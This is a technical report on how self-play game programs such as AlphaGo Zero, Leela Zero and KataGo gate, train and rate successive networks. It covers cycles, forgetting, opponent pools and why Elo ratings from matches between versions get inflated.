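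The developers called this "Always-promote with safeguards". A network with a serious bug would still fail, but otherwise the program would soon play the moves it had just learned, which would test whether they worked. The developers expected this to get the program out of dead ends faster. A participant in the discussion pointed out that a strict gate was more useful to Leela Zero, because it saved candidates after different amounts of training and relied on the matches to reject those that had fitted the training games too closely.

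SAI, another Go project based on Leela Zero, promoted every new network without a test in its first run on a 9 × 9 board (*SAI*, 2019). In the second run, it saved ten candidates in each generation and promoted whichever did best against the previous network. According to the SAI wiki, training without a test was quite robust, although the program's strength went up and down somewhat. SAI therefore settled on a compromise, promoting the best candidate even if it wins less than half its games.

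Each of SAI's candidate networks plays only 50 games, so the standard deviation of its score is about seven percentage points, too large to identify the best of several similar networks. According to the wiki, the matches are meant only to avoid very bad networks.

KataGo's gate in 2019 was similarly easy to pass. A new network had to win at least 100 of 200 games, so one as strong as the current network had a slightly better than even chance of passing. Wu also built each candidate by averaging several recent sets of weights, which smooths out some of the random variation between checkpoints. KataGo's training guide now lists the gate as optional. In the project's public run, which began in November 2020, volunteers also play separate rating games between many networks. By autumn 2026, the run had produced 106 million training games, 2.1 million rating games and 958 networks.

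Wang (2021), in *Searching by learning*, tested the gate's settings on 6 × 6 Othello. Thresholds of 50% and 60% both worked acceptably, but 70% was too high. Learning did not differ significantly between matches of 20, 40 and 100 games, but training took 33.5 hours with 20-game matches and 57.4 hours with 100-game matches. Wang ran each setting only once and judged it by the training loss, so these results are suggestive at best.

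Braun's chess project shows why the loss is a poor substitute for a match. His program applies routine updates without testing them, but it also switches from a small network to a larger one partway through training. At first it switched when the larger network's loss was low enough. This led it to adopt a network about 270 Elo points weaker than the old one, which means an expected score of only about 17% against it by the Elo formula. The larger network fitted the stored games better simply because it had trained on them more. Braun now requires the larger network to score at least 48% against the smaller one in two matches in a row.

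These projects differ in too many ways to show which gate is best. But several made good progress while promoting networks that had not beaten their predecessors, which suggests that winning that match does not drive the improvement. The gate is better understood as protection against bugs and unlucky updates.

### What the loop needs from outside

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but it did not learn from nothing. Silver and colleagues list what they gave it:

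- the rules, including which moves are legal in each position;
- a perfect simulator, so that the search can see exactly what position follows from any sequence of moves;
- a definite ending and a way of scoring it;
- the layout of the board as a grid, and the fact that rotating or reflecting it changes nothing.

People also chose the network's design and size, the schedule for shrinking the training steps, and the length of the run. The loop changes only the weights. Some knowledge of the game still speeds up learning. KataGo got better results from the same computation when Wu gave it extra information about the position and trained it to predict who would own each point at the end of the game.

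The simulator matters because the search tries 1,600 continuations for every move the program plays. Without exact rules, the search would evaluate positions that might never arise, and the network would learn from the resulting errors.

Human Go players usually stop when both can see whose territory is whose, but a program early in training may pass long before that. DeepMind therefore trained AlphaGo Zero under Tromp-Taylor rules, which give a definite score to any final position, and ended every game after at most 722 moves.

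AlphaGo Zero also resigns games that look lost to save time, but resigning a winnable game puts a wrong result into its training data. To limit these errors, it plays 10% of its games to the end even if they look lost, and adjusts the resignation threshold so that it gives up fewer than 5% of the games it could have won.

In one of Braun's earlier chess runs, unreliable game results made the program play worse. The program stopped games after 250 moves, counting both players' moves, and used the estimate from a shallow search as the result. It had also left late positions out of the main training data, so it was bad at finishing games it was winning. More games then reached the limit, and their unreliable results weakened its play further. At the worst point, between 27% and 32% of games ended at the limit.

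Braun brought the late positions back and had the program search fully before estimating an unfinished game. The program recovered, but he made other changes at the same time and can't say how much each one contributed.

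## Why training only to beat a predecessor can go in circles, and what prevents it

Every program in a chain can beat the one before it without the programs getting any better. The simplest example is rock-paper-scissors. Suppose each agent always plays the same move, and procedure (a) trains each new agent to beat its predecessor:

| Generation | Always plays | Score against predecessor | Score against generation 1 |
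|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | – | – |
| 2 | paper | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | scissors | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | rock | 100% | 50% (all draws) |

Generation 4 is the same player as generation 1. Each challenger won all its games, so each would have passed AlphaGo Zero's 55% win-rate threshold. Anyone who added up the gains from match to match would think generation 4 was far stronger than generation 1.

The safest way to play rock-paper-scissors is to choose randomly among the three moves with equal probability, because no opponent can then expect to do better than break even. But a player that does this can also only expect to break even, so it would pass a gate that requires a 55% win rate against its predecessor only by luck. The gate would keep promoting a cycle of players, and would usually reject the one that nobody can exploit.

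Go doesn't require this kind of randomness. The players take turns and see the whole board, so a perfect player could always play the same move in a given position. But programs that are still learning are far from perfect, and one program's habits can work well against a second program and badly against a third.

### Skill and cycles

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, separate skill from this effect of particular match-ups. They write φ(v, w) for agent v's advantage over agent w, measured so that φ(w, v) = −φ(v, w). They prove that the advantage always splits into two parts:

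φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w) + c(v, w)

Here f gives each agent a single number for its skill. The cyclic part, c, averages to zero over all of an agent's possible opponents, so any advantage it gives against some of them comes with a disadvantage against others. The Elo formula assumes c is always zero.

In an invented example, B is 50 Elo points more skilled than A, and C is 50 points more skilled than B. The cyclic part is worth 150 points to B against A, to C against B, and to A against C.

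- B leads A by 50 + 150 = 200 points and wins 76% of their games.
- C leads B by 200 points as well, and also wins 76%.
- C leads A by 100 − 150 = −50 points, so it wins only 43%.

C is more skilled than A by 100 points, but it loses to A more often than it wins. Each agent's skill rating is its average lead over all three agents, counting zero for itself, which gives −50 for A, 0 for B and +50 for C. Adding up the gains from only the first two matches would put C 400 points above A and predict that C beats A in 91% of games.

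Balduzzi and colleagues point out that self-play relies on c being small, because it assumes that a new agent that beats the current version will also beat all earlier versions. When c is large, a long series of such wins can produce no overall improvement. They also warn that the games played so far may not reveal a cycle. For example, paper looks like a simple improvement on rock if no agent has played scissors yet.

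### Where real games have their cycles

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In the construction, each player starts by placing stones on its own half of the board in a pattern that encodes an identifying number. Both players then look up in a table which of them is supposed to win that pairing, and play accordingly. The table can contain any set of results, including an enormous cycle. Nobody would play Go like this, so the proof shows that long cycles exist but not that a program in training would run into them.

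Czarnecki and colleagues built about 1,000 agents for each of several games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on a 3 × 3 board, to find out where cycles occur among more ordinary players. The agents used standard search methods with different search depths and random seeds, and some were designed to lose. For StarCraft II, a real-time war game, they used agents from the training of DeepMind's program AlphaStar.

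They then sorted the agents into groups. The first group contained the agents needed for a mixture that no other agent can beat on average (a Nash equilibrium). They removed that group and repeated the procedure with the remaining agents. A large group means that many styles of play are about equally good overall but counter one another. The groups were largest at middling strength and shrank towards both the top and the bottom, like a spinning top.

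If Go on a full board has the same shape, a chain of programs is most likely to go in circles at intermediate strength, and less likely to do so as it gets stronger. Czarnecki and colleagues add that search and learning from human games let a program start at a higher level of play, where fewer styles counter each other. But a 3 × 3 board is tiny, and even there the strongest agents had no single best style.

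Czarnecki and colleagues also tested how many opponents a learner needs. They started with a population of the weakest agents and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest available agent that beat the population on average. Small populations went in circles in all the games. Larger ones got further before circling, and above a critical size the process reached the strongest agent in almost every experiment.

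In a simplified model, rock, paper and scissors players all belong to one skill level, and every player on the next level up beats all three. A learner that has to beat only its predecessor can keep cycling from rock to paper to scissors and back. If it has to beat all three, it must reach the next level, because each player on the lower level beats only one of the others.

### Forgetting

A second problem is that a neural network stores everything it has learned in one set of weights, so training it on one kind of position also changes how it plays others. Suppose generation 5 learns to defend against an early attack. Later versions stop playing the attack because it no longer works, so it disappears from the training games. By generation 25, the weights may have changed so much that the old attack works again.

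An old version can beat a newer one because of a cycle or because the newer one has forgotten something. In a cycle, no single player could cope with all the opponents, just as no move in rock-paper-scissors beats both of the others. But a network that forgot its defense against an early attack could have kept it along with everything it learned later, and training on a few of the old games might have been enough to preserve it.

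OpenAI ran into this problem with OpenAI Five, its program for Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a "strategy collapse", in which an agent needs only a narrow set of strategies to beat its previous version and forgets how to play against other opponents.

### Training against many past versions

One remedy is to train against more than one past version. The classic form is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951. Each new player learns the best reply to the average of all the players before it.

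In rock-paper-scissors, the second player again answers rock with paper. The third faces an equal mixture of rock and paper, and its best reply is paper, which wins half the time and draws the other half. The fourth faces one rock and two papers, against which paper and scissors do equally well. If we break ties in favor of a new move, the players are one rock, two papers, three scissors, three rocks, three papers and so on. The first 300 players include 100 rocks, 101 papers and 99 scissors.

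Each of these players is still easy to beat because it always makes the same move, but the average of all the players improves. A program can use this average by picking one of its past versions at random before each game, or by training a new network to imitate the average.

(The plain chain of rock, paper, scissors and rock also has the right average, but only because the three moves are symmetrical. The average in fictitious play approaches a mixture that nobody can exploit in every two-player, zero-sum game with a finite number of strategies, even when some strategies should be more common than others.)

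Balduzzi and colleagues compared several training methods in two games with strong cycles. One was Colonel Blotto, in which each player secretly divides ten coins among three areas, and whoever puts more coins in an area wins it. With the same number of training steps, agents trained against the average of all past agents did much better than the final agent from self-play.

Keeping all the agents from the self-play run, instead of only the last one, improved its results. In Blotto, self-play then slightly outperformed training against the average, but it was still the worst method in the other game. Some of the benefit of a pool may therefore come from having several different agents to play with at the end, not just from training against them.

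OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against past ones. OpenAI added the current version to the pool of past opponents every ten iterations and gave each opponent in the pool a score that determined how often it was chosen. A new opponent started with the highest score in the pool. An opponent's score fell slightly when it lost to the current agent and stayed the same when it won. Over time, this shifted games towards past versions that could still beat the current one.

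The split reflects a trade-off, because games against old versions help the network keep its defenses, but it usually wins them and so learns little from each one. When DeepMind trained AlphaGo Fan's policy network, it drew opponents from a pool at random, without this preference for harder ones.

AlphaStar goes further, because some of its opponents train specifically to find weaknesses. DeepMind first trained its agents to imitate human players, then had them play each other in what it called a league. KDnuggets' *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players* (2019) lists three kinds of agents:

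- Main agents train against themselves and all the past players in the league.
- Main exploiters train only against the main agents.
- League exploiters train against all the past players, looking for weaknesses that the whole league shares.

From time to time, each agent adds a frozen copy of itself to the league, and the main agents then have to learn to beat it. When an exploiter adds a copy, it can go back to the version that imitates people, which helps it find new strategies instead of refining old ones. An exploiter can be useful even if it plays badly in general, because its purpose is to expose the main agents' weaknesses.

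Main exploiters follow procedure (a) quite closely, because they train to beat one particular opponent. The narrow tricks that make (a) unreliable as a chain are what make these exploiters useful in the league. According to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. It had learned from both human games and the league, so we can't tell from its rating how much the exploiters contributed.

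### Digital Red Queen

Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, tried a chain of this kind in Core War, a game in which short programs called warriors share a computer memory, typically of 8,000 cells. Each warrior tries to make its opponents crash, for example by overwriting their instructions, and the last one running wins.

In each round, a large language model writes and modifies warriors, and an evolutionary procedure keeps the best one for each of many types of behavior. In the first round, the goal is to beat a single starting warrior. In every later round, the new warrior has to do well in battles that include all the previous winners, which stay frozen. This resembles fictitious play, except that the earlier warriors all fight in the same battle instead of being faced separately.

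Kumar and colleagues first ran many single rounds of training, each against one human-made opponent. Together, the resulting warriors beat or tied with 283 of 294 human-made ones. But a single warrior beat only about 28% of the human-made ones, because it had adapted too closely to its training opponent.

After more rounds, the new warriors did better against human warriors that they hadn't trained against. Warriors from separate runs also came to behave more alike, which suggests that they were converging on a good general way to play. The comparison with single rounds doesn't isolate the effect of the growing pool, since a warrior from a later round has also evolved for more rounds.

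A growing pool of opponents also slows the chain down, because each new warrior changes the task less than the last one did. By round 20, the latest predecessor is only one of 20 opponents.

### Why AlphaGo Zero needs no pool

AlphaGo Zero did not play against old versions of itself in its training games. Even so, Silver and colleagues report that it learned smoothly, without the "oscillations or catastrophic forgetting" that earlier research had suggested. In October 2017, the writer Gwern Branwen asked the AlphaGo team why training was stable, since both self-play and deep reinforcement learning were known to be unstable.

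David Silver thought that training was more stable when the network learned from the much better moves found by search. AlphaGo Fan's method instead made many small adjustments to the network's move probabilities, and each such adjustment can undo something the network learned earlier.

Thomas Anthony had developed a very similar method called Expert Iteration, in which a neural network learns to imitate a search that serves as the expert. He gave a more detailed explanation. He thought an agent could become unstable by forgetting how to play positions it no longer reached, or by learning to exploit a weakness in its opponent instead of learning good moves.

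Search helps counter forgetting because it considers moves that the current network would rarely play. An opponent trying to reach a position that the network handles badly will usually have to play some moves that the search has already found good replies to, so it may already be losing by the time it gets there.

To see how search helps with the second problem, suppose, again with invented numbers, that White usually makes a mistake in a certain position. After the mistake, White's evaluation is −0.8. A better reply would give +0.4, but the network gives the mistake a probability of 0.95 and the better reply only 0.05.

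Without search, Black learns to aim for this position because White keeps losing from it. White eventually learns the better reply, and Black then has to unlearn the plan. By then, both networks have played many games in a line that was never good for Black.

With search, Black looks ahead to the position while deciding whether to go there. By the simplified scoring rule from the start of the report, the first simulation tries White's usual mistake, whose score then falls to −0.8 + 0.95/2, or about −0.33. The better reply still scores 0.05, so the next simulation tries it and evaluates it at +0.4. If the following eight simulations also choose it, White's average over all ten is +0.28. The search rates the position as bad for Black, so Black goes elsewhere, and the network never learns to play for the mistake.

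In Anthony's account, the search finds the answer to a weakness before the network learns to exploit it. This works only if the search tries the better reply and the network rates the resulting position as good. If the network also misevaluates that position, the search can miss the weakness, as later attacks on trained Go programs showed.

Anthony could also rule out some other explanations from his own experiments:

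- AlphaGo Zero's training data changes slowly, because each new batch of games replaces only 5% of it. Anthony replaced all the data at every iteration, and learning still seemed very stable.
- AlphaGo Zero adds random noise to the first step of each search. Expert Iteration was stable without it.
- AlphaGo Zero rotates and reflects positions. Expert Iteration was stable with and without this.

These results show that none of the three features is necessary for stable learning. They don't show that search is the cause of the stability, because he described no run that removed only the search. Branwen made a similar complaint about the AlphaGo Zero paper, which tested network designs in detail but not what made training stable.

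Branwen argued that the gate, which stops a worse network from taking over, isn't enough to explain why self-play is stable, because it can preserve improvements but can't produce them. It only helps if training keeps supplying better networks, and a program can also decline gradually in ways that the test match doesn't detect. He added that if such a simple test made self-play stable, researchers would not have needed pools of past opponents.

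The rock-paper-scissors chain supports Branwen's point, since every generation in it passes the gate. Later projects support it too. AlphaZero and several open projects learned well with a weaker gate or none, but all of them kept the search.

### What exact policy iteration guarantees

There is also a theoretical reason why Go is less prone to cycling than rock-paper-scissors. AlphaGo Zero's training loop only approximates policy iteration. In exact policy iteration, a program keeps a separate entry for every position. Each round, it works out the result from every position if both sides keep playing as they do now, then switches to the move with the best result in each position.

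Against a fixed opponent, no round of training can make the policy worse in any position, and the program eventually finds the best reply. This argument is not enough for self-play, because the opponent changes too, but another argument works for any game of limited length in which the players take turns and see everything.

After the first round of exact policy iteration, the program plays perfectly when only one move is left, because it has compared the final results of every legal move. In the second round, it evaluates those positions correctly, so it also learns to play perfectly with two moves left. Each round adds at least one more move. AlphaGo Zero's training games last at most 722 moves, so this process would reach perfect play after at most 722 rounds.

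Individual versions can still lose to their predecessors. Early in the game, a new policy relies on results that can be misleading because they assume the opponent still plays the old way. But these errors can't cycle forever, because correct results gradually spread from the end of the game to earlier positions. In rock-paper-scissors, the same procedure does cycle forever, because both players choose at the same moment and neither can see the other's move and compare the results of each reply.

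AlphaGo Zero can't carry out the exact version, and its approximations weaken the guarantee in several ways:

- It sees only a tiny fraction of all positions, and mostly the kinds that its current way of playing leads to.
- It stores its knowledge in shared weights, so correcting one position can spoil another.
- It judges positions from the results of actual games, which include mistakes and random moves.
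- It improves its moves with 1,600 simulations, which may miss the best one.

With these approximations, a new network may be worse than the old one, and nothing guarantees that the loop ends in perfect play. Longer searches reduce the last problem, and random moves in the training games reduce the first. Experiments are then needed to determine how well the loop works in practice.

### Learning Go without search

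*Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026) describes QZero, a program that starts from random weights, learns only from self-play, and uses no search in training or in play. QZero is a partial test of whether stable self-play in Go requires search, because if search were essential, a program trained without it should fail or go in circles.

QZero's network gives every legal move a value, Q, which estimates the final result if the player makes that move. The program chooses moves at random, with higher probabilities for higher values. In training, a move's probability is proportional to e^(Q/α), where α is 0.081, so a move with a value 0.1 higher than another is about 3.4 times as likely. For comparison, the reward for winning by half a point is about 5.35, and for winning by 50 points about 8.4.

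After each move, training shifts the move's value towards a target. Leaving out an adjustment that encourages varied play, the target is

r − Σ π(a′) · Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward, which is zero until the game ends, s′ is the next position, and the sum is the opponent's average value over its possible moves a′, each weighted by its probability π(a′). The formula subtracts this average because what is good for the opponent is bad for the player. The final result spreads back through the game one move at a time, much as in TD-Gammon. The program improves because better values make better moves more likely, without first searching for those moves.

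This kind of learning can easily go wrong, because the network learns from its own estimates, which start out random. Liu and Wang tried three times to start training without special measures, and each time the network ended up giving everything the same value. They then began with an "ignition phase", in which the network learns directly from who won each game, and all three attempts succeeded.

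QZero also keeps learning steady in other ways. It trains on random samples from a store of up to 300 million recorded moves, later reduced to 150 million. It uses a slowly changing average of its recent weights to choose moves in self-play and calculate training targets. The adjustment for varied play keeps it from settling on a few moves too soon.

Training took about five months on seven graphics processors, one for playing games and six for learning. Liu and Wang changed the settings often during the first two months and kept them fixed for the last three. The program then settled at 5 dan on an online Go server. They estimate that this rank, a strong amateur level, corresponds to 2,000 to 2,100 Elo points.

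Liu and Wang call QZero comparable to AlphaGo, but they are comparing the networks without search. They rate AlphaGo's network at about 2,200 Elo, which is hard to reconcile with the 1,517 that DeepMind reported for its policy network alone. AlphaGo Zero's network reached 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. By the Elo formula, QZero would win about one game in 300 against AlphaGo Zero's network, even if neither used search.

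It is hard to say how much of this gap comes from leaving out search, because QZero had a tiny fraction of DeepMind's hardware and a network about half as deep as AlphaGo Zero's largest one. Liu and Wang also report that QZero was still improving when they tested it.

The QZero paper measures progress with a score that adds up the latest network's win rates against earlier versions, and this score rose in nearly a straight line. This is a better check for cycles than a match against the predecessor, because it includes many older opponents. But if the number of earlier versions also grows steadily, the score would rise in a straight line even if each new network won only half its games against each of them. QZero's rank against human players is therefore the stronger evidence that it learned to play Go well in general.

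QZero learned Go from scratch to a strong amateur level without search, but this doesn't show that the approach would stay stable up to AlphaGo Zero's level or be as efficient. Liu and Wang leave open whether learning or search makes better use of the same computation.

### Self-play without search or a pool

A result from another game suggests that both remedies are sometimes unnecessary. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for an online war game in which players move at the same time and see only part of the map. The agent trained only against its current self, with no search and no past opponents, even though we would expect cycles in such a game.

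After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent ranked first on the game's public ladder for ten weeks in a row. It also beat the two highest-rated human players by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18. An earlier agent for the same game had trained against a small population and used extra rewards for useful actions. Its developers found that without those rewards, self-play led to an overly aggressive style that opponents could exploit.

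Straka and colleagues used two simpler safeguards. They rewarded the agent for keeping some randomness in its choices, so that it would not commit to a narrow strategy too early. They also played the final games with an average of the network's weights over roughly the last 1,000 training iterations, instead of the latest weights.

In all three of Straka and colleagues' large runs, the averaged network was ahead of the latest one at every test from iteration 4,000 on. Its lead averaged 65 Elo points but had shrunk to 32 by iteration 39,000. They suggest that the averaged network keeps some ability to handle opponents that the latest network no longer meets. If so, averaging serves some of the same purpose as an opponent pool, though it combines weights instead of strategies and covers only recent versions.

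## How gains over a predecessor are measured, and why they can mislead

Silver and colleagues rated the four main versions of AlphaGo in one tournament, with five seconds per move. The steps and expected scores in the table come from those ratings.

| Version | Hardware | Elo rating | Step from the row above | Expected score against the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 176 graphics processors | 3,144 | – | – |
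| AlphaGo Lee | 48 Google chips | 3,739 | 595 | 97% |
| AlphaGo Master | 4 Google chips | 4,858 | 1,119 | 99.8% |
| AlphaGo Zero | 4 Google chips | 5,185 | 327 | 87% |

(AlphaGo Fan's rating is higher than the 2,890 quoted earlier because that figure was for AlphaGo on a single machine.)

A separate match provides a check on the last step. With two hours per player, Zero beat Master 89 games to 11, very close to the 87% that the formula predicts. But 100 games leave a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the result fits any rating gap between roughly 260 and 470 points.

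Zero also beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0 under the same conditions. This was the version from the three-day run, not the one rated 5,185. A clean sweep gives only a lower limit for the rating gap. A player with a 97% chance of winning each game wins 100 in a row about one time in 20, and a 97% chance corresponds to a gap of about 600 points. The real gap is probably at least that large, but a score of 100 to 0 is consistent with both 600 points and 1,400.

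The 1,119-point step from AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Master is the largest and probably the least certain. By the formula, AlphaGo Lee would win about one game in 630 against Master, and no other player in the tournament was rated between them. Unless the tournament was very long, the exact size of this step depends on at most a handful of wins by AlphaGo Lee.

Silver and colleagues knew that games between versions of AlphaGo could distort the ratings. They therefore kept the earlier ratings of AlphaGo Fan and three older programs, and included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol. Without these human results, they write, AlphaGo's ratings would be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias". They list no results against humans for Master or Zero, so these two ratings, the highest, depend on games between programs.

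The ratings also compare complete systems. Master was rated 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee while running on a twelfth as many chips. Silver's colleague Julian Schrittwieser said the saving in computation came mainly from a better network design and better training. We therefore can't tell from this gain how much stronger AlphaGo would have become from more self-play alone.

### Three handicap stones, two very different steps

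At the May 2017 talk that Okun reported, David Silver also described the versions' strength in handicap stones. He said AlphaGo Fan could give four stones to the best earlier programs, AlphaGo Lee could give three to AlphaGo Fan, and Master was three stones stronger than AlphaGo Lee. In October 2017 Silver repeated that Lee and Master had each beaten their predecessor while giving it three stones.

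If AlphaGo Lee was three stones stronger than Fan, and Master three stones stronger than Lee, a stone was worth about 200 Elo points in the first step and about 370 in the second. Some of this difference may come from rounding, because a program that wins while giving three stones is at least three stones stronger but might also have won giving four. Neither account includes the win rates.

A handicap stone is a head start on the board, while an Elo gap measures how often the stronger player wins. How many Elo points a stone is worth depends on how much the players' results vary from game to game.

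Suppose one player is better than another by 12 points of territory on average (the numbers are invented). If the margin has a standard deviation of 40 points, the better player wins 62% of games, a gap of about 85 Elo points. If the standard deviation is 15 points, the same advantage wins 79% of games, a gap of about 230 Elo points. Strong players make fewer large mistakes, so their margins probably vary less, and each handicap stone then corresponds to a larger Elo gap. pookpooi, who estimated about 366 Elo points per stone from Silver's chart, also suggested that the Elo gap per stone is larger at higher levels.

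The rules of the handicap games matter too. According to pookpooi, AlphaGo kept its 7.5 compensation points when it gave four stones in the 2016 tests, which made the real handicap closer to three stones. The games described in the 2017 talk had no compensation.

Silver warned against applying any of these handicaps to games with people. One of his two reasons was that the networks had trained on even games rather than handicap games, so the extra stones put them in unfamiliar positions from the first move.

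AlphaGo also chooses moves to maximize its chance of winning, regardless of the margin. When it is ahead, it often gives up points it doesn't need. It beat Ke Jie by only half a point in the first game of their match. Professional players suggested to Okun that a version with a three-stone head start might therefore give its opponent many chances to catch up. If so, a stronger version could win a handicap game that it would have lost to a more careful opponent.

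Silver's other reason also applies to even games. He said that because AlphaGo trains by self-play, "it is specially good at defeating weaker versions of itself".

In June 2016, a Go forum user called wineandgolover passed on a Chinese newspaper's claim that the latest AlphaGo could give a four-stone handicap to the version that had played Lee Sedol. In the thread, *Is AlphaGo already four stones stronger?*, he suggested that the new version might have learned to exploit the weakness that led to AlphaGo's one loss to Lee. It could then beat the old version consistently without having improved nearly as much against people. Another user soon found a slide from a Google talk that described the new version as stronger, but "definitely not four stones!"

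### How small gains add up on paper

Larger errors can build up over a long chain of networks when a project rates each new one only by its match against the previous one. A 55% win rate adds about 35 Elo points, so 100 promotions add about 3,500. By the Elo formula, the first network should then win about one game in 560 million against the last. Nobody can test that directly, and there are two reasons to expect the real gain to be smaller.

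One reason measured gains can mislead is that a gate passes lucky networks as well as good ones. The next table applies AlphaGo Zero's gate, which requires at least 221 wins in 400 games, to 1,000 checkpoints with an invented mix of strengths. For simplicity, each checkpoint's strength is given relative to the network it faces.

| Checkpoint's true chance of winning a game | Checkpoints | Expected promotions | True gain for each |
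|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 750 | 15 | 0 |
| 52% | 200 | 21 | 14 |
| 55% | 50 | 24 | 35 |

The gate promotes 60 networks. Their measured gains are at least 35 points each, or at least 2,100 in total, while their true gains add up to about 1,130. Most of the promoted networks are better than their predecessors, but each needed a good result to pass, and the measured gain includes the luck in that result. A project can avoid this error by rating each promoted network from new games instead of the games that earned its promotion.

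Without a gate, random errors can overstate or understate each gain. Borrmann (2018), in *Self Elo*, simulated this for Leela Chess Zero's rating chart. In his model, each of 100 networks is about one Elo point better than the last, and each comparison takes 450 games, of which 40% are draws. The standard error is about 13 points for one comparison and about 127 points for the sum of all 100, which is more than the real gain of 100. About one such chart in five would end lower than it began, even though every network was an improvement.

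The other reason is that strength is not always transitive. The result of a match against the predecessor includes any cyclic advantage in that pairing, as in the earlier example where C was 400 points ahead of A on paper but lost to it more often than it won. Playing more games per match reduces the effect of luck, but it measures a cyclic advantage more precisely rather than removing it.

### Leela Zero against a fixed opponent

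Leela Zero rated its networks by this kind of chain, with random play set at zero. In 2018 a user called chut asked in the forum thread *What is the Elo scale used by Leela Zero?* why the program had already reached 12,000 when AlphaGo Master was below 5,000. One reason is that the two scales start in different places, so their absolute numbers aren't comparable. Another is that the gains on Leela Zero's chart were too large.

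The evidence comes from official test matches against ELF OpenGo, which Facebook AI (2019) described as a benchmark for other researchers. The Leela Zero project tested its successive networks against the same ELF network. Uberdude, another user in chut's thread, collected the results. The last column is the difference between ELF's implied rating and Leela Zero's.

| Date (2018) | Leela Zero's own rating | ELF's win rate | ELF's lead in Elo |
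|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May | 10,730 | 93% | 468 |
| 20 May | 11,185 | 90% | 375 |
| 29 July | 11,806 | 72.5% | 168 |
| 30 July | 11,844 | 79.5% | 236 |
| 25 August | 12,236 | 69.7% | 146 |

From 4 May to 30 July, Leela Zero gained 1,114 points on its own rating scale. ELF's lead over it shrank by only 232 points, so Uberdude concluded that the self-play ratings were inflated by a factor of about five. Because the project calculated ELF's rating from Leela Zero's, ELF's rating on the chart also rose by 882 points, although the network had not changed. A gain that large implies that the July version would beat the identical May version in more than 99% of games.

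The inflation factor depends on which matches are compared. Up to 29 July, Leela Zero gained 300 points against ELF and 1,076 on its own scale, a factor of 3.6. The network tested on 30 July, the first in Uberdude's list with a larger design, had a higher self-play rating than the one tested the day before but did worse against ELF. In the discussion of Borrmann's post, a mathematician called MathAndreas put Leela Zero's inflation factor at about three.

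Leela Zero evaluated new networks with a test that could stop early once there was 95% confidence that the new network would win 55% of games. The Chinese text of the project's FAQ says that its Elo figures may not be very accurate, although the test can still show which network is stronger. An older version of Leela Chess Zero's FAQ warned that self-play tends to exaggerate gains.

It is less clear how much of the inflation came from luck and how much from the similarity between the networks. One user in chut's thread thought luck was the main cause. Another thought the networks had kept improving at the same things while sharing weaknesses that ELF could exploit. A long match between two distant versions of Leela Zero would help separate these explanations, since it would exclude the luck in the promotion matches between them, but the networks would still be similar.

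### Better tests

Testing every new network against the same outside opponent avoids adding up many small errors. Luck still affects the match results, however, and the opponent becomes less useful once the program beats it nearly every time. MathAndreas suggested comparing every new chess network with a reference network, and choosing a new reference whenever the gap became too large. The project would rate each reference against conventional chess programs and older references.

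Giving the stronger program less computing power can also keep the score away from 100%, and unlike handicap stones, it doesn't change the starting position. Even with a large handicap of this kind, KataGo won more than 80% or 90% of its games in tests against well-known older opponents.

An opponent counts as "outside" only if the program has not learned from it. Leela Zero's training data included games played with ELF's network, and Uberdude noticed that Leela Zero had begun to play more like ELF. Some of Leela Zero's progress against ELF may therefore not carry over to other opponents.

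Match results also depend on how much computing each program gets. In a match described in *LZ's progression*, Leela Zero's network 183 beat a newer version of ELF in about 56% of games when each side ran 1,600 simulations a move. But Leela Zero's network was slower, and when another user gave both programs five minutes a game, ELF beat network 184 by 14 games to 6. On faster hardware with seven minutes each, ELF won 12 to 2, although it had White in every game. In the same time, ELF completed about two and a half times as many simulations.

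The limit of 1,600 simulations also made one of ELF's weaknesses matter more. ELF sometimes tried to save stones from a ladder, a long chase across the board that ends in capture. In one position that Uberdude checked, ELF needed just over 2,000 simulations to detect the danger. He counted the very short games that ELF lost, assuming that most came from this blunder. They made up 5.7% of an earlier match against network 178 and 9.2% of the match against network 183. Leela Zero's overall score rose from 50.3% to 56.5% between the two matches, so more than half of the improvement came from these short games.

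Matches with equal time on the same hardware are the better test for choosing which program to use. Matches with equal numbers of simulations show which network guides the search better, although a larger network then uses more computation per evaluation.

Even a broad set of ordinary opponents can miss a serious weakness if none of them tries to exploit it. FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* describes training an opponent specifically to beat one program. The resulting attack also won some games against ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero without further training. Matches between programs that share a weakness may never reveal it.

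### How KataGo rates its networks

KataGo's public run combines several of these remedies. In its rating games, networks play a variety of old and new networks instead of only their predecessors, which KataGo's website says is meant to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects. The website warns that the ratings might still be "mildly inflated" because all the opponents are KataGo networks.

The ratings are estimated from all these games together, so new games can change old ratings. In the forum thread *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks*, KataGo's developer, lightvector, explained that if new games lower the estimated gain of a group of early networks from 2,050 points to 2,000, every later rating falls by 50. The later networks are no weaker, because only the differences between ratings mean anything.

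lightvector also considers small differences more reliable than large ones. A gap of 1,150 points should mean 750 wins for every loss, but no project plays enough games to check this. In practice, such a rating means that one network wins about three games in four against a second, which does the same against a third, and so on for about six steps. That is still a chain, and it can still mislead if strength is not a single quantity. KataGo's advantage is that many different pairings connect its networks, so one lucky match has less influence.

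KataGo chooses its strongest network by subtracting twice the uncertainty (standard deviation) from each network's rating and taking the highest result. Suppose one network is rated 13,250 with a standard deviation of 30, and another is rated 13,230 with a standard deviation of 10. The first scores 13,190 and the second 13,210, so KataGo picks the second. This makes it harder for a network to come first through a few lucky games.

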